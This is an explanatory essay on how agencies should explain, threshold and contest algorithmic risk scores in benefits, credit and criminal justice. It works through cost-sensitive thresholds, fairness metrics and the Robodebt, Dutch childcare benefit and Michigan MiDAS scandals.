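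Explanations may be more useful for training staff than for live cases. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations could teach people which facts matter and when to trust the AI over their own judgment. An agency could try this with closed cases, where staff can compare the explanation with the known outcome.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

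Unlike the people in these experiments, claimants know their own lives. A claimant who is wrongly told that she has moved abroad can see the mistake without training, but she needs to know that the agency has made a decision and that a model played a part in it. Green notes that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice of them and have no real means to inspect or challenge them.

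The person affected needs to see the actual values the model used. "We considered your travel history" is not enough, because the mistake may be a single missing flight. She also needs to know which inputs affected her score. A model may use 130 inputs, and without this information she could spend weeks correcting a wrong telephone number that made no difference.

The person affected also benefits from knowing what would have changed the result. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan had she owed £1,000 less, and its records include a £1,500 debt she has repaid, she can see that the mistake led to the refusal. This information is useful even when it concerns something she can't change. Learning that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger won't help her qualify, but it may give her grounds for a discrimination claim.

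An explanation does little good unless someone has the power to correct the record, run the model again and reverse the decision, preferably before any payments stop. If the false entry came from another organisation, that organisation must correct it too, or the next update will bring the error back.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In a February 2025 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her creditworthiness insufficient. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The customer asked for this information, and the dispute over what she should receive reached the court.

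The court held that the agency must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might meet its duty by telling her the extent to which changes in her data would have led to a different result. The court linked this duty to the right to contest an automated decision, since people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand.

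The agency also couldn't refuse access simply by calling its method a trade secret. It had to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much the customer could see. The court ruled out Austria's general rule denying access when it would reveal a business secret.

Companies that rely on post-hoc explanations should be concerned about the words "actually applied", because these explanations may not match the model. A short point score would be easier to explain lawfully, though a company would probably still have to show the customer her own data and say how the points led to the refusal.

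The right that the judgment interprets mainly concerns solely automated decisions. If a clerk reviews the case properly, the decision may fall outside that category, and the claimant may lose her right to an explanation of the score. Better review could then leave her less able to contest the result. The SCHUFA judgment reduces this problem where the clerk nearly always follows the score. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, Article 86 provides for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a person made the decision with the system's help.

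### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders in 2022 that there is no exception for complicated models.

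The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a point score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer. In this invented case, an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 10 for existing debt:

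| | Payment history | Existing debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 | |
| Average of people who just passed | 30 | 22 | Debt (12 points short) |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 28 | Payment history (25 points short) |

Both answers are lawful and accurately reflect the score. Since lenders can list several reasons, the applicant would probably see both factors, but she wouldn't learn how much debt she would need to repay. The lender may write just "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or by how much.

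American law does more to help applicants correct the record. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistake, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. But neither law makes the lender reconsider the application once the agency has corrected the report, so she may have to apply again.

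### A wrong payroll record and a disputed rule

Suppose a benefits agency uses a published point score and stops payment on any claim with 4 points or more. The score and the case are invented.

| Item | Points | Claimant's file at first | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll record shows undeclared earnings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shares a bank account with another claimant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lives in temporary accommodation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
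| Total | | 7 | 4 |

The clerk sees that earnings contributed the most points to the score, so she opens the payroll record first. It wrongly shows wages of £900 in March, but nothing in the score gives her a reason to doubt that entry, so she reasonably concludes that the flag is right.

The claimant knows that she has never worked for that employer. She gets a letter confirming that the employer typed the wrong National Insurance number and the wages belong to someone else. The agency removes 3 points. Because the score is readable, she can check the new total herself and see that 4 points are still enough to stop her payment.

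She now objects to the points for temporary accommodation. The council placed her there after she lost her home, and she thinks the agency is punishing people for being homeless. The agency replies that claims from temporary accommodation are wrong more often. Both statements may be true. Her record is correct and the points were added up correctly, and the clerk has no authority to change the score.

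To argue the point properly, the claimant needs information about other people's cases. Suppose 200 of the agency's 1,140 flags depend on the accommodation item, and 14 of those 200 claims are incorrect. Dropping the item would spare 186 people a wrongly stopped payment and let 14 incorrect claims through. Using the earlier figures for deciding which cases need review, £400 for each wrong stop and £600 for each incorrect claim paid, dropping it would avoid £74,400 of harm at a cost of £8,400. If the agency valued the harm of a wrong stop at only £40, the benefit would fall to £7,440, which is less than the cost, and the agency would keep the item.

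The readable score shows the claimant which item decided her case and how many points it carries. It can't determine how much harm a stopped payment does to someone in temporary accommodation. If the appeal tribunal can only check whether the agency applied its score correctly, she will lose. She would have to take her objection to someone with power over the score, such as the minister responsible for it or a court that can rule on whether the item is lawful.

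## Penalties, help and the cost of a wrong flag

The claimant in temporary accommodation lost her payment partly because of where she lived. A housing office could use the same facts about her, and even the same score, to decide whom to call and offer advice. The score would be no more accurate, but if it were wrong, she would get an unnecessary phone call instead of losing her income.

### One score, two kinds of action

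A punitive action takes something from the flagged person, such as money, liberty or custody of a child, while a supportive action offers something, such as advice, money or treatment. "Punitive" here describes the effect of an action, not its motive. HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit was punitive because families lost money, even though HMRC didn't intend to punish anyone. Chouldechova likewise counts higher bail as a penalty, although in law it isn't one.

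*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a pretrial risk score in American courts helps judges decide whom to jail until trial and can also help them choose defendants for supervised release, which lets people go home under conditions. In Cook County, Illinois, the condition is electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, provided counsellors and social services. Defendants with the same score could therefore be jailed, electronically monitored or given a counsellor.

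### The probability that justifies acting

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, studied decisions in which the two kinds of mistake have different costs. The basic rule is short enough to derive here. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, C_FP the cost of acting on a wrong flag, and C_FN the cost of leaving a true case alone. An agency that acts has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × C_FN. It should act when

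*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

***p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

The next table applies this to the 1,140 flags in the worked example, 160 of which are correct. The costs are invented and have no unit, because only their ratio affects the threshold. For the advice, a missed case is a claimant whose honest mistake grows into a debt because nobody helped correct it.

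| | Cost of a wrong flag | Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Cost of acting on every flag | Cost of ignoring every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the benefit | 9 | 1 | 90% | 8,820 | 160 |
| Offer advice | 1 | 9 | 10% | 980 | 1,440 |

Since only 14% of the flags are right, they justify offering advice but not stopping payments. That 14% is an average, so a few flags might be more than 90% likely to be right, and the agency could stop payments on only those claims.

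Of the flags that depended on temporary accommodation, 7% were right. Whether acting on them was worthwhile depended on the harm of a wrong stop, because that harm affects the threshold. If a missed claim costs £600, the threshold is 40% when a wrong stop does £400 of harm, but only about 6% when it does £40, so 7% is high enough only in the second case.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how much worse they consider one error than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, an agency that stops all 1,140 payments is behaving as if one missed claim were more than six times as bad as one wrongly stopped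 payment. Few ministers would say this in public, so it is useful to ask them whether they accept that ratio.

A threshold works as intended only if the probabilities are accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of a medical screening test in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one in three. A patient with a true risk of 40% should be flagged, but an overconfident model, which pushes its estimates too far towards 0 or 100%, puts the risk at 23% and doesn't flag the patient. If the probabilities are accurate, an agency that replaces a penalty with an offer of help can keep its model and change only the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains this for any change in the relative harm of errors.

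Whether to offer advice also depends on how well it works, because the cost of a missed case should include only the loss that acting would have prevented. If advice prevents a third of the damage, the 9 in the table becomes 3 and the threshold rises to 25%, which these flags don't reach. The offer is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 68% of the damage. Below that, the agency wastes money even if the advice harms no one.

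### What makes a wrong flag cost more or less

The difference between 9 and 1 depends partly on whether an action takes something from people or gives them something. Several other features of the action also affect how bad a wrong flag is, and an agency can often change them without changing the model.

Reversibility matters because many mistakes are discovered after the decision has taken effect. A court can't give back a month someone wrongly spent in jail. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but repayment may not undo the damage if the claimant has already lost her home.

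Notice before a penalty gives people time to correct a mistake, so fewer people suffer from one. But delay harms people who are waiting for money, which is why the median delay of one day for wrongly flagged advances matters so much to DWP's defence of the model.

An agency that must look for wrong payments has milder options than stopping them. Suppose a missed claim always costs 1. If stopping a payment without warning costs an honest claimant 9, the threshold is 90%. If a month's notice cuts the average cost to 2, the threshold falls to 67%. Asking for one document while the payments continue might cost only 0.1, for a threshold of 9%. The agency's 14% flags would justify that request, even though it is a fraud check rather than an offer of help.

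If help requires consent, people can decline a mistaken offer. Someone who doesn't need debt advice, for example, can turn it down and lose only a few minutes. But some people who need the advice will also decline it. The choice also isn't really free if refusing counts against people later.

A flag meant to help someone can still harm them through stigma. One American police department used a model to pick out officers at risk of a harmful incident with the public, so that it could offer them training or counselling. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a free toolkit for checking models for bias, reports an audit in which only 28% of the model's flags were right. An officer whose colleagues learn of such a flag may face lasting stigma. Perhaps for this reason, the audit looked at wrong flags as well as missed cases, even though the department meant the training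 to help.

### Which mistakes make a model unfair

When an action could hurt people, Saleiro and colleagues recommend comparing how often the model wrongly flags people in each group. When the action mainly helps people, they recommend comparing how often the model misses people in each group who need it. Each kind of error has two rates, shown here for the worked example.

| Action | Rate to compare between groups | In the worked example |
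|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Share of correct claims that the model flags (false positive rate) | 10% |
| Punitive | Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 86% |
| Supportive | Share of true cases that the model misses (false negative rate) | 20% |
| Supportive | Share of unflagged claims that are true cases (false omission rate) | 0.45% |

The choice can reverse which group seems to be at a disadvantage. Chouldechova shows that, among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the extra penalty for a flag times the difference in their false positive rates. With COMPAS's false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, a flag that added 100 days in jail would give black defendants who don't reoffend 22 more days on average than white defendants who don't. Halving the extra penalty would halve the gap without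 changing the model.

She restricts this analysis to penalties, and notes that some scores bring what people may see as a benefit. The PCRA, a score used in the American federal courts, is meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. COMPAS missed 28% of the black defendants who reoffended and 48% of the white ones. If a COMPAS flag brought 100 hours of counselling instead of jail, white defendants who needed the counselling would get 20 fewer hours on average than black defendants who needed it. Provided that defendants wanted the counselling, the same scores would then disadvantage white defendants instead of black defendants.

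Knowing that an action is punitive doesn't settle whether to compare false discovery rates or false positive rates. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, imagine two groups with equal false discovery rates, where 10% of the people in jail from each group are innocent. Nearly everyone in the first group is guilty, and its only ten innocent members are all in jail. The second group has 2,730 innocent members, of whom 30 are in jail. The false positive rate, which is an innocent person's chance of being in jail, is therefore 100% in the first group and 1.1% in the second. The example is extreme, but it shows why equality on a single rate is poor evidence of fairness.

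Programmes with few places need another measure. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that chose 150 people for help in staying out of the criminal justice system, from about 400,000 who had had repeated contact with it. Among those not chosen, 5.6% of African Americans and 3.5% of white people returned within six months, and the researchers treated this gap as bias. But 150 places can hardly change the rates in such a large population. About 17,600 of the 400,000 would return, and only roughly 110 of them were among the people chosen. Any other model would have left almost the same gap, because the groups' rates of return differed to begin with.

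Rodolfa and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on *Aequitas*, later acknowledged this difficulty. For small programmes they suggest comparing recall, the share of people in need who get a place. If a programme helps 0.6% of the people in need in one group and 0.3% in another, it serves the first group twice as well, even though it misses almost everyone in both. An agency that wants to narrow an existing gap could aim for higher recall in the group with more need.

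### Looking for causes instead of offenders

Setting a threshold or measuring an error rate assumes that there will be a prediction. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue that the debate over criminal-justice scores has focused too much on bias and accuracy and too little on what the scores are for. They want researchers to use data to find out what reduces crime, instead of predicting who will commit it.

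American risk scores of the 1970s relied on facts such as age and criminal record, which predict reoffending fairly well but which nobody can change. A high score based on such facts gives a judge a reason to detain a defendant but doesn't show what would make release safer. Detention may also make reoffending more likely, because people in jail can lose their jobs and contact with their families. Barabas and colleagues cite research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, increased reoffending in the long run. In *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis on Philadelphia court records, Laufer (2019) also found some evidence that imprisonment leads to later convictions, which then raise the person's next score.

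Later scores added factors that can change, such as drug use and unemployment, so that staff could choose a suitable treatment. Barabas and colleagues object that the method still finds only factors that correlate with reoffending and may not cause it. For example, heavy policing can increase both arrests and resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict rearrest, but a course that reduced resentment wouldn't reduce arrests if the heavy policing continued. The method can also miss causes. If nearly everyone arrested is poor, poverty won't help a model tell one defendant from another, so the model may give it no weight even if it causes much of the crime.

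They propose using machine learning to suggest possible causes and then testing these, preferably in a randomised trial. Suppose a model shows that defendants who live far from the courthouse often miss hearings. A court could give half of them, chosen at random, a free bus ticket and compare attendance. If the tickets work, the court has a way to reduce missed hearings as well as predict them.

A judge has to decide about today's defendant before anyone has finished a randomised trial of the intervention. Such trials are also rare in criminal justice. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers had evaluated only 16% of interventions with randomised experiments. They recognise the ethical objection to withholding help from a control group, but reply that medicine faces the same problem and has rules for dealing with it. When a trial is impossible, researchers can compare similar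 people who happened to receive different treatment, though they may overlook another difference between those people that explains the result.

Even when the court knows what works, it still needs prediction. If it can afford only 100 bus tickets, it has to decide who gets them. The argument is therefore most convincing as a criticism of courts that use a score to choose a penalty without knowing whether the penalty reduces the harm. It is weaker where an agency already has effective help and needs to find the people who could benefit from it.

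### When mistaken help does harm

Saleiro and colleagues assume that mistaken help does not harm its recipients, writing that giving the 150 places to people who wouldn't have returned to the criminal justice system "will not hurt them". This may be true of a voluntary programme with good services, but agencies also describe as help some actions that people have reason to avoid.

Supervised release can expose people to surveillance. Liu and colleagues note that closer supervision can lead to more technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions rather than new crimes. A defendant who would have come to court anyway might miss a check-in and end up worse off than without the programme. An electronic tag is better for him than jail but worse than release without conditions, so whether the flag hurts him depends on what the judge would otherwise have done. An agency that calls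 supervision "support" should therefore say what the supervision replaces.

Help can also be compulsory. Under an American scheme for unemployed people, states scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and those with high scores had to attend employment services and training. A claimant who would have found a job without this help lost time she could have spent looking for one.

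Information that people give to get help can later be used against them. Barabas and colleagues report cases in which judges cited a needs score in sentencing, although the score was meant to guide probation. A defendant who admits to a drug problem because he hopes for treatment might receive a longer sentence. The agency that collected the information may not have intended to punish anyone, so protecting defendants requires a rule about who can use the score.

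Some programmes intrude on people's privacy before offering any help. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities have used to decide which homeless people get housing first, takes about an hour and includes questions about stigmatised parts of a person's life. Cities have far fewer homes than applicants, so many people answer the questions and get no housing. The questionnaire's developer has since said that cities should phase it out, after evaluations found that it missed some people's vulnerability and worked worse for certain groups.

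When places are scarce, a wrong flag can also hurt someone other than the person flagged. In the programme with 150 places, 73% of the model's choices were right, so about 40 places would go to people who didn't need them while thousands of others went without. The city's existing method was right only 43% of the time and would have wasted about 86 places. A measure that counts only harm to the flagged person leaves out these wasted places, because they don't harm the people who get them.

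A lottery may spread such places more fairly. In one project, Rodolfa and colleagues found large differences by race and age in how often the top 150 flags were wrong. The differences were smaller among the top 1,000, and accuracy was only a little lower. They suggest drawing 150 people at random from the 1,000 with the highest scores. A lottery would also suit a programme that can't tell whether the person ranked 150th has a greater need than the person ranked 151st.

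### High risk and likely benefit

When places are scarce, an agency has to rank people instead of asking whether each one passes a threshold. It could give priority to those most likely to come to harm or to those who would benefit most from help, and these may be different people.

Suppose a housing office has one appointment left with an adviser. Ana owes a year's rent, and advice won't clear the debt. Ben is behind on his rent because he made a mistake on a form, which an adviser could correct.

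| | Risk of eviction without advice | Risk of eviction with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | −30 points |

An office will choose Ana if it ranks people by risk and Ben if it ranks them by benefit. With 100 such pairs and 100 appointments, ranking by risk would prevent about 5 evictions, while ranking by benefit would prevent about 30.

Statisticians write the risk of eviction without help as E[Y(0) | X]. Y is 1 if the person is evicted and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the value Y would take without the advice. X is the recorded facts, such as rent owed, and E[… | X] is the average among people with those facts. For people like Ana, that average is 0.9.

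The effect of help is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], where Y(1) is the eviction outcome with the advice and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The effect is −0.05 for people like Ana and −0.3 for people like Ben. A more negative effect means less eviction, so people like Ben benefit more.

The American employment scheme ranked people by their predicted time on benefits, a measure close to risk. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Black and others which found that this prediction was generally unrelated to how much the compulsory services helped, so the scheme assigned people to services using a score that couldn't identify who would gain from them. Liu and colleagues also estimated that supervised release in Cook County reduced missed court dates somewhat more among high-risk defendants, and also more among white non-Hispanic defendants than among the other groups. Choosing defendants by expected benefit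 could therefore put more white defendants in the programme, though whether that favours them depends on how they feel about electronic monitoring.

Benefit is much harder to measure than risk. If Ben gets the advice and keeps his home, nobody can observe whether he would have lost it otherwise. Researchers can only compare people who got the advice with people who didn't, ideally assigned at random. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) points out that this also makes fairness difficult to check, because an auditor can't count how many people in each demographic group would have benefited but were missed.

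Even the risk without help is hard to estimate. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, explain that most scores are trained on records in which some people had already received help. Suppose the office used to advise everyone like Ben, and 20% of them lost their homes. A model trained on those records would give Ben a risk of 20%, not the 50% he would face without advice. The office might then decide that he was safe and withdraw the advice that had lowered the risk for people like him.

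One remedy is to train the model only on people who received no help. This works if the records include every fact that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome. If advisers turned away people who sounded confident on the phone, and nobody recorded this, the model would learn from an unusually capable group and underestimate everyone else's risk.

An agency may still prefer to help people at the highest risk. Liu and colleagues accept that this can be a moral choice to put the worst-off first, but they want institutions to state it openly and consider what they give up by making it. Coston and colleagues note that the usual standard in child protection is to identify the riskiest cases, because the agency has to act when it suspects that a child is in danger. It could hardly ignore a child because the family seemed unlikely to benefit from help.

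Ranking by benefit can also be used against people. Laufer warns that courts could use estimates of who responds to treatment to identify defendants who are "beyond hope" and recommend confinement. But Ana's 5 points measure only the benefit of advice. If the office paid off her arrears, her risk might fall from 90% to almost nothing, and she would gain more than Ben. When help is that effective, the people at highest risk also benefit most, so the office can rank them by risk alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles County programme that predicts who will become homeless and offers them money, where predicting risk is enough if the money nearly always works.

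## When a flag triggers a penalty

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan have all had to compensate people whom their benefit systems wrongly accused. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of past benefits. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and reclaimed what it had already paid. Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to find and punish fraud. Useful questions in each case are what raised the flag, who had to prove what, what happened before anyone checked, and how the government undid the harm.

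### What raised the flag

Robodebt and MiDAS used fixed, human-written rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator. The Dutch tax office used officials' own criteria and, from 2013, also a model trained on past applications.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Australian benefits depend on actual income in each fortnight, so this method works only for people with steady pay. Students were especially likely to be caught because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

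Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. In this invented scheme, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of the 13 fortnights at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
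| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefits | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$975 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$5,525 |

She reported everything correctly and received what she was due, yet she appears to owe A$5,525. Suppose another woman earns the same wages but claims benefits during the 13 fortnights when she is working, and hides her income. She owes all A$6,500. Averaging gives her the same A$5,525 debt as the honest woman, so she keeps A$975 of the money she took.

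MiDAS made a similar mistake. It compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't give weekly figures, the system divided the quarterly total equally among the 13 weeks, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Someone who earned $2,600 in four weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned $200 every week, including the weeks when she claimed benefits.

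*Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (NL Times, 2020) reports that the Dutch tax office regarded parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of the childcare bill themselves, and that it treated dual nationality as suspicious. The learned model helped choose which applications officials examined. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), criticises "unsubstantiated risk scores", but also blames badly drafted laws, budget cuts and courts that failed to protect people. An interpretable model would not have fixed those problems.

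Robodebt shows that even when an interpretable rule lets people see a mistake, someone with the power to stop the scheme still has to act on it. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. But the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the method of assessing income wouldn't change.

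### Who had to prove what

Under Robodebt, a person whose figures didn't match had to explain the difference. If she didn't give enough information, the department recorded a debt. According to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. She might therefore have needed payslips from a casual job she had left years before.

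In Michigan, a flagged claimant received a questionnaire that asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of reasons to choose from. If she chose "I needed the money", MiDAS found that she had committed intentional fraud, even if she had answered "no" to the first question. It did the same if she said someone else had filed her claim.

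Claimants who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, were also judged guilty of intentional fraud by default. Many may never have seen the questions. MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years, so some of the people it wrote to had long since stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to log in. The emails notified them that they had correspondence but didn't mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same addresses.

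Dutch law made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information about their childcare. Many lost their benefit without learning why, so they could not show that the reason was wrong.

### What happened before anyone checked

The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting their current benefits, taking their tax refunds or withdrawing money from their bank accounts. Appeals can't stop a faulty scheme if the agency treats each defeat as a mistake in one case. An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government continued to use it in other cases.

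Michigan added a penalty of two to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties because she had not answered the questionnaire. Her case is complicated because someone had opened her online account 22 times in the year before the decision, and her statements about what she knew were inconsistent.

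According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014, and he appealed on time. Six months later, the agency seized his tax refund before resolving his appeal. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

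Staff sometimes took part in MiDAS decisions. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an early appeal ruling, says that no human took part in finding fraud, but the claimants later dropped this argument and called the human oversight cursory instead. Staff could make the decision themselves, but they had to follow the same if-then rules as the computer, so they had little chance to correct it.

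In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. The investigators may have received clearer cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. Both error rates were far too high for a fourfold penalty.

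The system's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended it. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the number of reversals at 43,928. If "most" means more than half, at least 65% of the reviewed cases involved a real overpayment, but only 30% involved fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been a passable way to look for overpayments, but the agency used it to decide that people had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the often-repeated 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

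According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch tax office ordered parents to repay all the childcare benefits they had ever received, sometimes because of a tiny error. Some parents lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

### How the governments undid the harm

Australia abandoned averaging in November 2019 and agreed to refund what it had collected. SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports an earlier payout of more than A$1.8 billion. That figure presumably includes cancelled debts, since the government had collected less than half that amount. Victims received a further A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million.

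About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Bereaved relatives can also claim if a false debt contributed to a death and they became ill as a result. The last payments should arrive in July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

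Michigan began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, and the lawyers who brought the case report that more than 3,000 people can share it (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). That averages less than $6,700 each. The state estimates that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. According to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), the settlement is for only some of them, those who had to pay or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard.

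Dutch redress has made the opposite error, compensating people who weren't victims. The government expected several thousand victims and has compensated 44,000 people, each with at least €30,000. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had decided to believe parents who said they never received a letter warning that their benefit would stop. The tax office's records showed that many had received one, but ministers blocked officials from using those records. The ministry hasn't explicitly denied the report, and says it would have to reassess every file to know the number.

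If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. After years of demanding proof from parents, the state accepted their word even when it had evidence against their claims. I think the mistake was understandable, because checking every file would have delayed payments to real victims. The government could have paid a smaller sum on trust and checked the records before paying the rest.

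### Hearings before a loss

American courts had considered these questions long before MiDAS. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York objected that officials could stop their payments first and hold a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled that the state must hold a hearing before it stops welfare. The state must tell recipients its reasons, let them present their case in person and question hostile witnesses, and have someone impartial make the decision. The court reasoned that an eligible person who lost this money might have nothing to live on during the dispute. It recognised that the state would pay some ineligible people in the meantime, but thought prompt hearings could limit the cost.

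Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to require the same hearing for a man who was losing disability benefits. It set out three things to weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take it wrongly, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interests, including the money and work that the safeguard would cost

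George Eldridge lost because disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need. The court also thought written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for the decision, so an oral hearing would prevent fewer mistakes than in a welfare case.

The test resembles a comparison of expected costs. A safeguard is worth having if the total harm of the mistakes it prevents exceeds its cost. For example, if asking an employer for weekly wages costs $20 and prevents one wrong penalty of $5,000 in every 50 cases, it prevents an average loss of $100 per case. The court didn't put figures on the three factors, and judges can disagree about how much a month without income matters.

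MiDAS does badly on this test. Unemployed people had a great deal to lose, most of the fraud findings were wrong, and checking weekly wage figures would often have revealed the mistake. The same reasoning would have counted against the Australian and Dutch systems, although American precedents don't bind those countries.

### Safeguards

The agency should check the fact that is most likely to be wrong before it takes any money. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, that fact was when the person had earned the wages. A second official who repeated the averaging would have got the same wrong answer. American federal law already requires something like this check. According to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, a 1988 act bars agencies from cutting off anyone's benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond.

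**Payments should continue during a dispute.** Bauserman's right to appeal was of little use to him because the agency could take his tax refund in the meantime. Similarly, Uber's drivers could dispute a suspension only after they had lost their income. The problem seems to have continued in Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a later $55 million settlement over orders to repay benefits before the agency had dealt with people's protests and appeals.

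An agency should also have to prove that a debt exists, because it can demand records from employers, while a former claimant may have no payslips and no lawyer. Treating a missing reply as proof is especially dangerous. If honest and dishonest people are equally likely to miss a letter, a missing reply gives no information about who is dishonest. When Michigan's examiners reviewed the MiDAS cases, they overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to respond.

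This burden can be too heavy when only the claimant knows the facts, such as whether a partner has moved in. A reasonable compromise is to require claimants to answer specific questions and provide documents they can easily get, while the agency must still prove the debt. If a claimant ignores several requests that she has definitely received, the agency could suspend future payments without finding her guilty of fraud.

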